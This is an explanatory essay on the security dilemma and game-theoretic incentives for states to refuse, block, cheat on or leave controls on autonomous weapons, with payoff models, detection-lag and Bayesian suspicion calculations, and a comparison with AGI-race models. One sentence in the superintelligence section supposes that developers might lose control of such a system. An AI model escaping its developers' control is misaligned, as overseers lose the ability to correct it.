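# The security dilemma and the incentives to defect from international controls on autonomous weapons

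## The security dilemma, arms control and autonomous weapons

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so that they respond in kind. Scholars developed the idea around 1950 with armies, fleets and atomic bombs in mind. It now also applies to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Diplomats have debated limits on such weapons in Geneva since 2014 but have not agreed on any binding rules. Some governments may simply want the weapons. But a government could also prefer a world with limits and still not commit to them, because it fears what its rivals will do once it is bound. The security dilemma is the standard explanation for that fear.

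### Anarchy and the vicious circle

The security dilemma starts from anarchy, which in this field means the absence of any authority above states that could enforce their agreements. A firm can sue over a broken contract, but a government whose rival breaks an arms treaty mostly has to look after itself. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a policy of cooperation may bring large benefits if others cooperate but disaster if they do not. Because governments know this, they can all end up worse off than they need be, even if every one of them wants to preserve the status quo.

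The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that when groups live side by side with no higher authority over them, each worries that another might attack, dominate or annihilate it, and so gathers power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, they keep gathering power with no natural stopping point. This can happen even if no group has aggressive aims. Herz called this process the "vicious circle of security and power".

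The English historian Herbert Butterfield reached much the same conclusion at the same time, in a lecture published as *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950) and then in his book *History and Human Relations* (1951). He observed that during a war each side sees only the enemy's sins, but that long afterwards historians often find that both sides were half right and that "a terrible predicament" had brought them into conflict. Butterfield thought the cause was psychological. A government knows that its own intentions are peaceful but cannot feel the fear it causes in the other side, so it mistakes the other side's precautions for malice.

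Butterfield saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming their mutual suspicion, while Herz thought that leaders who understood the dilemma could soften it. *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* traces this contrast through the nuclear age. Butterfield also had little faith in conferences, which he expected to change only "the locality and the setting" of the tragedy (quoted in *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics*, 2026). Anyone who thinks arms control is worth attempting agrees with Herz, at least in part.

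Most people now know the security dilemma in the form Jervis gave it. He pointed out that a nervous person at home can bar the windows or avoid dark streets without threatening law-abiding people. States have few precautions that harmless. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy can also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, the Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, told Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought this was half right. The German fleet was indeed directed against Britain, but the British tended to forget that German trade and colonies were vulnerable to the Royal Navy whatever Britain intended.

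He added that a rival that is content today may not be content in ten years, since leaders change, opportunities appear, and no government can bind its successors. Even a government that correctly believes its rival is peaceful therefore has only limited reassurance when deciding which weapons to give up permanently.

### Fear and aggression

An arms race can arise from a security dilemma, in which states arm because they fear each other, or from one state's desire for its neighbour's land. The two call for nearly opposite remedies, because concessions may calm a frightened state but encourage an ambitious one.

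Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, split the dilemma into two decisions. A government must first interpret why the other side is arming, whether to protect itself or to change the status quo, and then respond with deterrence or reassurance. Misplaced suspicion creates hostility that neither side wanted, while misplaced trust leaves a state open to coercion. If the government concludes that the other state is a definite threat, Booth and Wheeler hold that it faces a "strategic challenge" rather than a security dilemma, even if its conclusion is wrong. Their example of the dilemma is Britain in the mid-1930s, which was unsure what the new Nazi regime wanted and had to choose between confronting German rearmament and accommodating it.

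So the dilemma applies when neither side wants conquest but neither can prove this to the other. On their account, proof is hard for two reasons. First, no government can fully know what another's leaders are thinking, and leaders keep secrets and sometimes deceive. Second, weapons are ambiguous, because even defensive ones can support an attack if their owner also has offensive weapons. The George W. Bush administration defended missile defences as protection against limited attacks, especially from Iran and North Korea. Critics abroad answered that the same defences could one day support an American nuclear strike by stopping any enemy missiles that survived it.

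This can happen even when leaders act rationally. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser describes Jervis's argument as the rational foundation for the "spiral model", in which states that seek only security still drive one another into competition. Jervis argued that the severity of the spiral depends on how easy attack is relative to defence and how easily observers can tell defensive arms from offensive ones.

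A frightened state and a greedy one can both build armed drones and refuse a treaty, so researchers cannot tell from the refusal alone which kind of state they are studying.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This wording follows the US Department of Defense definition quoted in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (Klare 2019). People still build and launch such a weapon, and usually tell it what type of target to look for, but they do not choose or approve the particular target.

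Governments have been working on a shared description of lethal autonomous weapons systems in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 parties. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft, covered any combination of weapons and components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human has set the parameters of the target. On 4 September 2026, hours before the group adopted its final report, the chair explained that the revised description is based on what a system can do. According to a United Nations transcript, the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's design purpose or primary function.

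Autonomy in this sense is older than artificial intelligence. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, points out in Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons* that an American Civil War landmine already had the essentials: a sensor, a way of processing what it sensed, and a trigger. A ship's Phalanx gun can fire at incoming missiles by itself, but it cannot go looking for targets, and a crew stands by to take over. Israel's Harpy drone can look for targets, circling over an area for hours to find and destroy enemy radars.

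Autonomy can therefore be thought of as a scale. At one end, a person steers the weapon remotely and decides when it strikes. In the middle, the machine finds a possible target and a person approves or rejects each attack. At the far end, the machine both selects and attacks targets. Klare reports that the US Army has described its own plans as a similar progression, from tethered machines through wireless remote control, teleoperation and semi-autonomous functions to full autonomy.

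The same weapon can operate at different levels of autonomy. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish-made drone that carries an explosive charge to its target. If its maker's claims are correct, it can classify objects by machine learning and attack on its own. The drone could then be used in three ways with the same airframe, motor and charge. An operator could watch the video, pick out a vehicle and guide the drone into it. The software could instead identify the vehicle and wait for the operator's consent to attack. Or the operator could assign an area and a type of target, and the software would select and attack a target without further instruction.

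A UN report on the war in Libya described Kargu-2 drones that "hunted down" fighters in March 2020, possibly the first time an autonomous weapon killed anyone. Turkey denied having used the drone that way, although, as Kallenborn notes, it seemed to accept that the drone could work autonomously. How the drones were used remains publicly unresolved. A drone's level of autonomy can also change mid-flight. Klare describes systems that would have orders to fire without human approval if they lost contact with their controllers. Radio jamming, which is routine in modern war, would then turn a supervised weapon into an autonomous one.

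### Why rivals might want limits

A control regime is the set of treaties, political commitments and shared rules by which states limit a weapon. It can treat related weapons differently. The Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists by their history as weapons and their civilian uses, and restricts each list differently. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), states agree separate protocols for separate weapons, including a 1995 ban on blinding lasers.

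Rivals sign such things when they share an interest in restraint, and with autonomous weapons there are several candidates.

The most obvious danger is accidents. In tests some years ago, an image classifier repeatedly mistook a turtle for a rifle, and a sticky note was enough to make another mistake an apple for an iPod. Current systems are far better, but on a battlefield somebody will be trying to fool them. Competition makes accidents more likely. Klare worries that states hurrying to match their rivals' presumed progress will field weapons before they understand their limits. He cites a 2018 warning from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, that the American military could feel compelled to build fully autonomous systems if an enemy had them. This vicious circle would leave both sides with weapons that neither fully trusts.

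Autonomous weapons could also cause escalation that nobody intended. Suppose the United States sends swarms of drones to track Russian or Chinese submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Both countries count on these hidden missiles to deter a first strike. If either believed that a swarm was about to find its submarines, it might feel pressure to launch its missiles before it lost them, even if the drones were on a routine patrol.

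Cost is the oldest argument for restraint, but it is probably the weakest one for limiting autonomous weapons. Jervis reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 about rival British and Russian railways towards Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The author wrote that if both sides built, Britain would have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off". He recommended building anyway, because Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, which a control regime is meant to make realistic. But much of the appeal of autonomous weapons is that they are cheap. According to Klare, naval analysts think that hundreds of robotic vessels might cost no more than one modern destroyer, so a finance ministry may see them as a way to save money rather than as the waste the theory predicts.

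The spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups should worry strong states in particular, since they have the most to lose when a cheap weapon narrows the gap in military power. Kallenborn considers simple autonomous weapons easy enough to make as a classroom project. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, warns that non-state armed groups could misuse autonomous weapons and that criminals and terrorists could use them.

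The ICRC's main concern is harm to civilians. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of unlawful killing, including of soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Whether an object is a lawful target can also change. A civilian bus may carry troops in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, and a weapon with the bus on its target list has to detect the difference.

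Not all governments accept this last point. Russia told a CCW preparatory meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons offer large advantages in limiting harm, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Advocates elsewhere argue that machines do not get tired or angry. The shared interest is therefore real but uneven. It looks strongest on escalation and on the spread of these weapons to armed groups, because both could threaten even a state confident in its own engineers.

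### Five ways to defect

Defection, a term from game theory, means acting against a shared restraint. A state that defects may have broken the law, but often it has not. Defection takes five forms.

Refusing to join an agreement is the simplest way for a state to avoid controls on autonomous weapons. The state keeps its freedom of action and violates nothing. It may refuse because it fears a rival that is also outside the agreement, or simply because it wants the weapon.

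*Blocking* goes further, because the state prevents the rule from being adopted at all. It works best from inside the negotiation. Parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a rule.

*Secret cheating* means accepting the rule and hiding the violation. It attracts a state only if the state expects to go undetected long enough to benefit, so it depends largely on what inspectors can see.

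*Open breakout* is a rapid move from compliance to a prohibited capability, with little attempt at concealment. Its success depends on how fast the state can move and how slowly others can react. A military with thousands of drones that wait for human approval might need to do little more than remove the approval step.

*Withdrawal* means leaving a treaty openly, usually under one of its own clauses. Jervis's point about time applies most directly here, because the government that leaves may not be the one that signed, or the rival may have changed.

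It is useful to distinguish the forms of defection because a remedy for one may not work against another. Better inspections will not persuade a government that blocks a treaty because it wants the weapons. Majority voting would prevent a single state from vetoing a treaty, but it would not help detect cheating.

Defection from controls on autonomous weapons has so far consisted mostly of blocking and advance refusals, because no treaty specific to these weapons exists. States can still break the general laws of war with an autonomous weapon, but they have no dedicated agreement to cheat on, break out of or leave. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the CCW's review conference closed on 21 November 2026 with two more years of talks and no commitment to binding rules. Russia had blocked formal negotiations, according to *‘You cannot hold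 a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Turkey, where the Kargu-2 comes from, gave one of the advance refusals in September, when it told the GGE that the group's work should not become a step towards a legally binding instrument. Evidence about cheating, breakout and withdrawal has to come from treaties on other weapons.

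## Payoffs that make defection rational despite a shared interest

Two rivals can both prefer a world with limits on autonomous weapons and still both build the weapons. Game theorists explain this by looking at how each state ranks four outcomes:

- T (temptation): the state arms while its rival restrains itself.
- R (reward): both restrain themselves.
- P (punishment): both arm.
- S (the sucker's payoff): the state restrains itself while its rival arms.

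"Arming" here means building or fielding whatever the limits would forbid. The two states share an interest in limits if both prefer mutual restraint (R) to mutual arming (P). Whether they act on that interest depends on where they rank the other two outcomes, arming while the other state holds back (T) and holding back while the other state arms (S).

| Game | Ranking, best to worst | Best choice if the rival restrains itself | Best choice if the rival arms |
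|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S | Arm | Arm |
| Stag hunt | R, T, P, S | Restrain | Arm |
| Deadlock | T, P, R, S | Arm | Arm |

### The three games

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a prisoner's dilemma about autonomous weapons, written by a language model to test other models. A defence minister is negotiating with the country's main rival while laboratories at home already fly prototype strike drones. The minister's preferred outcome is to press ahead while the rival holds back, which would bring a decisive edge in the air. The second-best outcome is a verifiable limit on both sides, with rough parity and less risk of accidental escalation. The third is an arms race with constant misfires and miscalculation. The worst is to respect the limit while the rival's drone swarms outmatch the minister's piloted aircraft and air defences.

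In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the two states choose only once, the minister does better by arming whatever the rival does. Arming earns T instead of the lower R if the rival holds back, and P instead of the lower S if the rival arms. The incentive to arm therefore does not depend on suspicion, and it would remain even if the minister had proof that the rival would comply.

In a stag hunt, each player wants to cooperate unless he thinks another is about to defect. The name comes from a story that Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, retells about hunters who have surrounded a stag. If they all hold their places, they all eat well. If one chases a passing rabbit, he eats a little, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. A government has these preferences about autonomous weapons if it would rather neither side had them than be the only one to own them, but does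 not want to be the only one without them. It might prefer that neither side had them because it expects its own weapons to misfire or to alarm a nuclear-armed neighbour.

Deadlock can also arise without suspicion, because at least one state prefers an arms race to mutual restraint. A country with excellent software and too few soldiers might expect to do better if both sides had autonomous weapons than if neither did. Oye credits the political scientist Harrison Wagner with the advice that anyone who sees states in conflict should first consider deadlock, as the more common explanation, and only then ask why they failed to realise a shared interest. States arm in both deadlock and a prisoner's dilemma, so other evidence, such as the diplomatic record, is needed to tell which game they are in.

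### How much confidence restraint requires

A government in a stag hunt has to decide whether it trusts its rival enough. Let p be the probability it assigns to the rival's restraint. If it restrains itself, its expected payoff is pR + (1 − p)S. If it arms, its expected payoff is pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint pays when

pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P,

which rearranges to p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S). The lowest probability that satisfies this is

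p* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

Compared with the other choice, a state loses P − S if it trusts a rival that then arms, and R − T if it arms against a rival that would have held back.

Suppose a government values mutual restraint at R = 4, arming while its rival complies at T = 3, mutual arming at P = 2, and complying while its rival arms at S = 0. Complying is then the better choice only if the chance that the rival complies is above p* = 2/(2 + 1), or 67%. A government that puts that chance at 60% will arm, even though it prefers mutual restraint and thinks the rival will probably comply.

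Now suppose that new weapons could overwhelm an unprepared army within days, so that S drops to −4. The threshold rises to 6/(6 + 1), or 86%. A government that is 75% confident its rival will show restraint would have restrained itself before but will now arm, even though neither side has become more aggressive and its confidence has not changed. If the rival makes the same calculation, it also has reason to arm, and each government's confidence in the other should then fall.

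Jervis argued that cooperation becomes more likely when exploitation does little harm to the victim and brings little benefit to the exploiter, when mutual cooperation is highly beneficial, and when mutual defection is very harmful. Each of these changes lowers p*.

### Repetition and hidden cheating

Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma looks more feasible if the same states play it repeatedly, since each can punish the other's defection later. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) made the best-known case for this with Tit-for-Tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) gives spy satellites as an example. Each superpower could leave the other's satellites alone because shooting one down would invite the same in return.

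Oye made this conditional on states being able to tell cooperation from defection and respond in kind. With autonomous weapons, cheating might stay hidden for a long time, and the damage done by the delay in detecting it can be calculated.

Suppose that both states promise restraint and that each will arm permanently if it catches the other cheating. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government gives to the next period compared with the present one. At δ = 0.9, a benefit next year is worth 90% of the same benefit now. An honest state earns R in every period, for a total value of R/(1 − δ). A cheat earns T for the d periods in which nobody notices and P in every period after that, which is worth [T(1 − δ^d) + Pδ^d]/(1 − δ). Honesty pays when R is at least T(1 − δ^d) + Pδ^d, or

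δ^d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If cheating is detected after one period, δ must be at least 0.50. The minimum rises to 0.79 if detection takes three periods and 0.87 if it takes five. If the periods are years, a government with a δ of 0.8 will keep a treaty if it expects cheating to be detected within three years, but will break it if it expects detection to take five.

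Fearon derives an equivalent condition in continuous time. His "detection lag" includes both the time the other state needs to discover a violation and the time it needs to respond. Detecting a violation at once therefore helps little if the state then takes four years to build its own weapons.

The formula also assumes the punishment still hurts when it arrives, which may be too optimistic for weapons. If the cheat's head start leaves it with 2.5 in each later period instead of 1, the right-hand side rises to 0.8, and a five-period delay then requires a δ of about 0.96. If the head start is worth 3 or more per period, honesty is never the better choice, however patient the state is. This is probably the most serious objection to relying on Tit-for-Tat in arms control, where a violation can weaken the state that is supposed to retaliate.

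### Who gains more

These payoffs include only a state's own gains. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states also care about relative gains, meaning who benefits more from a deal, because a partner that gains more could later use that advantage against them.

Suppose a treaty is worth 3 to one state and 5 to its rival, while an arms race is worth 2 to each. Both would gain by signing. But if the first state subtracts k times its rival's lead from its own payoff, it values the treaty at only 3 − 2k. For any k above 0.5, it prefers the arms race, and the result is deadlock. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets could easily produce such unequal gains. A populous country can find enough operators to approve every strike, while a smaller neighbour may have wanted autonomous weapons because it lacks those operators.

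Fearon thinks that relative gains block agreement only when states cannot promise not to exploit the advantage later and also cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves the balance between them. In the example above, negotiators could let the smaller country keep more of some other weapon. Grieco replied that states sometimes do receive unequal gains, which is true but does not explain why they failed to rebalance the deal. Fearon suggests that they could not agree on the terms.

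### Haggling over terms

The two-by-two games treat mutual restraint as a single outcome, but a treaty on autonomous weapons could take many forms. It might exempt ship-defence guns such as the Phalanx, loitering munitions that attack radars, such as the Harpy, or all weapons already in service, and each choice would favour some states over others. Fearon's model of cooperation accounts for such choices by having states first bargain over which agreement to adopt and then face a repeated prisoner's dilemma in enforcing it.

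He models the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out for its preferred deal and both pay for the delay. Imagine a scale from 0 to 1, on which one state wants a high number and the other a low one, and only two deals are feasible, x and the lower y. Let c₁ and c₂ be what the two states lose per year without an agreement, and let r be the rate at which they discount the future, so that a patient state has a low r. If both deals are enforceable and neither side gives in at once, the average delay is

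(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

With deals at 0.7 and 0.3 and costs of 0.5 each, the average time to agree is 0.25/r years, where r is the annual discount rate. States that discount the future at 10% a year take two and a half years on average, those at 5% take five, and those at 2% take twelve and a half. So although patience makes a treaty easier to keep, it also delays agreement, because a state that expects to live with the terms for decades has more reason to hold out for good ones.

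Monitoring matters even before a treaty exists. In Fearon's model, if neither side believes that any deal could be enforced, neither has a reason to bargain seriously, and they may negotiate only for publicity. He finds this pattern in the 1950s, when the Eisenhower administration used arms talks largely to win over public opinion. Once satellites made it possible to count missiles, the main obstacle to the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement of 1972 was a dispute over which missiles to include and what the levels should be.

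The 1950s also show how hard it is for observers to tell which game governments are playing. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could reach with Moscow, which is deadlock. Fearon sees a war of attrition instead. In a memo of June 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave Washington "should not be cheaply relinquished". On Fearon's reading, Dulles accepted the race because he expected the Soviet side to give up first, not because he preferred it to any agreement. A government that refuses limits on autonomous weapons today may likewise be counting on its engineers to keep it ahead until its rivals give in.

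Fearon admits that his main prediction, that patient states suffer longer standoffs, is difficult to test because nobody can measure a government's patience directly. He relies on broad comparisons, such as how long border disputes last and how quickly central banks agree to prop up a currency. These comparisons fit the model, but they would also fit other explanations.

Even asking for talks can weaken a state's position. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that advocates of nuclear arms control in Washington, Beijing and Moscow must worry about looking too eager, because the other side may then demand concessions elsewhere. A Russian official who wanted to revive arms control would have to overcome colleagues who would rather save it as a bargaining chip over Ukraine. Weisiger adds that leaders feel little urgency because nothing since the Cuban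 Missile Crisis has frightened them as much. In the model's terms, they expect little harm from delay, so they hold out.

### More than two states

Dozens of governments could obtain autonomous weapons, and Oye argues that cooperation becomes harder as the number of players grows. Suppose that in a stag hunt, restraint is the better choice only if every rival also holds back, and that a government must be 67% confident that they all will, as in the first example. With one rival, it needs to be 67% sure of that rival. With four rivals whose decisions are independent, it needs to be about 90% sure of each, and with nine, about 96%.

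The calculation overstates the problem somewhat. Most states worry about a few neighbours rather than all 128 parties to the CCW, and governments watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. But larger numbers also make punishment harder to target. If one member of a treaty cheats and the others arm in response, they threaten one another as well as the cheat.

As a remedy, Oye discusses splitting a large negotiation into bilateral or regional ones, which are easier to conclude but bring smaller benefits. Fearon notes that large groups have an advantage, because a state that holds out for better terms risks the others making a deal without it. This risk puts pressure on states that the others can do without, but little on a major military power, since its rivals have no reason to sign without it.

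### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Analysts disagree about which of these games fits military AI, and most of the recent argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence rather than weapons. AGI could replace people in most work, and superintelligence would far exceed them at nearly every mental task.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show that a single model can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The winner receives A and the loser B. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm c from accidents, misuse or war. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a less than even chance, x, of winning. Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B),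 before subtracting c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c, and a coordination game with the same ranking of outcomes as the stag hunt if it is smaller.

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the gain is 2.4. A shared cost (c) of 1 puts the countries in a prisoner's dilemma, while a shared cost of 3 puts them in a stag hunt. With these payoffs, the confidence a country needs in its rival is the gain divided by the cost, which is 80% when c is 3 and 20% when c is 12. The two camps therefore disagree mostly about how bad the shared danger is.

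*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as supporters of a race believe, then rivals might go to war to stop it, its developers might lose control of it, and whoever controlled it could dominate their own country. A state that trusted its rival to hold back would therefore hold back too.

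Katzke and Futerman use illustrative payoffs of R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. (Their table reverses the 2 and the 0 relative to the usual convention, but the text makes the meaning clear.) These give a p* of 11%, which fits their claim that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect. But the result depends heavily on S, which they set just one point below the payoff for a mutual race. If S were −10, p* would be 58%. They also say that a state concerned with survival would regard being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case, so a very low S is hard to rule out.

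*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) uses a more elaborate model to study a moratorium on superintelligence. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When two equally capable states compete for a winner-takes-all prize with little uncertainty about the technology, its formulas imply that both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma, in which each pauses if it expects the other to. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. If the winner takes only 70% of the advantage, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

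When one state is ahead, Roussel and colleagues find a further possibility, called "Subversion". The leader pauses because it is worried about catastrophe and likely to win anyway. The laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. Trust does not help, because the leader's restraint tempts the laggard to race.

For autonomous weapons, the same comparison is between the advantage of being the only side with them and the harm that arming would do to the side that arms. But the harm is usually much smaller than in the superintelligence models. A drone that attacks the wrong target may kill civilians or its owner's troops, but it does not threaten the survival of both rivals, and a defence ministry can hope that better engineering will fix the problem. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an online essay that supports the trust-dilemma reading of superintelligence, still treats building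 nuclear weapons as an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which each side loses 1 by building and takes 2 from a rival that has not built.

The prisoner's dilemma is the better starting guess for cheap battlefield drones. The trust dilemma is more plausible for weapons that could set off a nuclear war, such as swarms that hunt missile submarines, because the state that deploys them shares the danger. Either guess could be wrong, because both depend on preferences that governments do not publish. Cobben and colleagues used a language model to match 604 strategic AI risks to six standard games, and on average it matched each risk to three possible games.

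The race for autonomous weapons also differs from the race for superintelligence in how it ends. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the game stops once somebody builds AGI, so there may be no later round in which to punish cheating. States can keep building, copying and countering autonomous drones for decades, which gives them more opportunity to retaliate against cheating and so to sustain cooperation.

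Verification, however, looks harder for autonomous weapons than for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about international control of superintelligence partly because it would require huge data centres that satellites can see, whereas a drone's autonomy may lie in its software. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone", because its military and civilian uses are so alike and closely intertwined that inspectors would have to see a state's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman likewise expect arms control for AI in general to fail, and suggest that autonomous military drones may need their own agreements.

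## How suspicion that a rival is already cheating leads to defection

A government that cannot read the software in its rival's drones has to act on suspicion. In the stag hunt where new weapons could overwhelm an unprepared army within days, restraint was the better choice only if the government saw at most a 14% chance that its rival was arming. An honest rival can easily attract more suspicion than that, since a bad reputation or one misread satellite photograph may be enough. The precautions that a suspicious government takes can then push the rival into actually arming.

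### What a government may suspect

No treaty on autonomous weapons exists, so for now cheating would mean secretly building weapons that a government publicly says it wants to limit. A rival might already be doing this, or it might be honest today but abandon its restraint in a few years. It might also be honest but frightened because it thinks others are cheating.

Evidence can in principle show whether a rival has a hidden programme now, but it cannot settle whether the rival will cheat later, because there is nothing yet to find. Suppose a government closes a production line that would take five years to rebuild, and estimates a 3% chance each year that new leaders in the rival state will abandon the agreement. The chance that they do so within the five years is 14%, which is already as much risk as the government will accept, even if it is certain that nobody is cheating today.

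A government's worry about how it looks to its rival can have the same effect. It might be 95% sure that the rival has no wish to cheat, but see a 10% chance that an honest rival no longer trusts it and will arm in self-defence. The total chance that the rival arms is then 5% plus a tenth of the remaining 95%, or 14.5%, which is slightly too high for the government to keep complying. To ease this fear, the government would have to let the rival watch it, since watching the rival more closely does little to help.

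### Learning from weak evidence

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how fast suspicion of present cheating should rise or fall. Let s be the current suspicion, h the chance that monitoring catches a cheat in a given year, and f the chance that it wrongly accuses an honest state. After a year without an alarm, suspicion becomes

s(1 − h) / [s(1 − h) + (1 − s)(1 − f)],

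and after an alarm it becomes

sh / [sh + (1 − s)f].

A state's initial suspicion that a rival is cheating may have little to do with the weapon in question. Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, writes that American estimates of Soviet intent in the Cold War combined an analysis of Soviet capabilities with worst-case scenarios for their use. An analyst who works this way will start out highly suspicious of any country with a good drone industry.

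Suppose a government initially sees a 20% chance that its rival is cheating, and its monitoring never raises a false alarm. If the monitoring has a 30% chance each year of catching a cheat, one clean year lowers suspicion to 15% and a second lowers it to 11%, which is low enough for the government to hold back from arming. If the chance of detection is only 5% a year, suspicion takes eight clean years to fall to 14%. An honest rival would have to comply throughout those years while the government watching it still had good reason to arm.

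False alarms do more damage. Suppose that monitoring catches half of all cheats each year but also accuses 10% of honest states. A single alarm would then raise a government's suspicion of its rival from 20% to 56%. Out of 100 such rivals, the 20 cheats would set off ten alarms and the 80 honest ones would set off eight, so nearly half of the alarms would be false. It would take four years without another alarm for suspicion to fall back below 14%, and an honest rival has only a 66% chance of getting through those years without one. Even a government that started out only 5% suspicious would be 21% suspicious after one alarm.

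Turkey denied the report that Kargu-2 drones had autonomously hunted down fighters in Libya, but its denial could hardly settle the matter, because a government that had used the drones that way would probably have denied it too.

### How hedging confirms the fear

A government that suspects its rival of cheating can hedge instead of breaking a restraint at once, preparing to arm while staying within the rules. It might finish a prototype, train software to recognise targets, or buy drones that still wait for human approval. Its rival sees these preparations and has to judge what they mean.

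Suppose the rival started at 10% suspicion and thinks that a cheating state would make such preparations 90% of the time and an honest state 30% of the time. Seeing the first government's preparations should raise its suspicion to 25%, so it hedges as well. The first government, still at 20%, applies the same figures to the rival's preparations, and its suspicion rises to 43%. Both are now far above their limit of 14%, so both arm. Each is now right to suspect that the other is arming, although neither originally wanted to cheat.

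The first government was wrong to put the chance that an honest state would hedge at 30%. That may be a fair estimate for a state that nobody has threatened, but the rival hedged because it had just watched its neighbour do so. If the first government had recognised this and put the figure at 80%, the rival's preparations would have raised its suspicion only from 20% to 22%. It would still have been too suspicious to show restraint, but two years of decent monitoring that found no violations could have lowered its suspicion enough.

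Governments seem to find this correction hard to make. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, Abbe (2026) recalls the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian and visited the Soviet Union. Bronfenbrenner reported in 1961 that Soviet citizens had a distorted picture of the United States "curiously similar" to the American picture of them. Each side read the other's actions as aggressive, and he warned that such beliefs could become self-fulfilling. Abbe sees the same mirror image today between the United States and China, which describe each other's conduct as expansionist and escalatory.

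### How a small risk can spread to everyone

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that even without misperception, a tiny chance of facing an aggressive rival can lead two rational governments to arm.

In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, each gets 0. A government that holds back while the other builds loses d. A government that builds incurs a cost c, and gains μ if the other does not build. The cost can be political or psychological as well as financial, and each government knows its own cost but not the other's. All costs are below d, so any government would build if it were sure that the other would. A government whose cost is below μ builds regardless of what the other does.

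A government that sees a probability p that the other side will build does better by building when

c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd.

Suppose that d is 10, μ is 0.4, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. The 5% of governments with a cost below 0.4 will always build. A government that knows this faces at least a 5% chance of meeting a builder, so it builds if its own cost is below 0.88, as 11% do. That raises the chance of meeting a builder to at least 11%, and by the same reasoning 18% build. Further steps raise the share to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%, even though 95% of governments would most prefer that neither side build. Governments can reason through all these steps before any of them has built anything.

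The fear spreads to every government if F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of governments whose cost is c or lower. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. An even spread of costs satisfies it, because at every step some of the governments still holding out are only slightly more reluctant than those already building. If the same 5% always built but everyone else had a cost of at least 4, the fear would stop at 5%, because a one-in-twenty chance of meeting a builder would not be enough to make anyone else build. Mutual arming would still be possible, because arming is always the best reply to an opponent who arms, but so would mutual restraint.

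Each government must also be unsure how costly the other finds the weapon. If everybody knew exactly how costly one of them found it, the chain of fear would not start.

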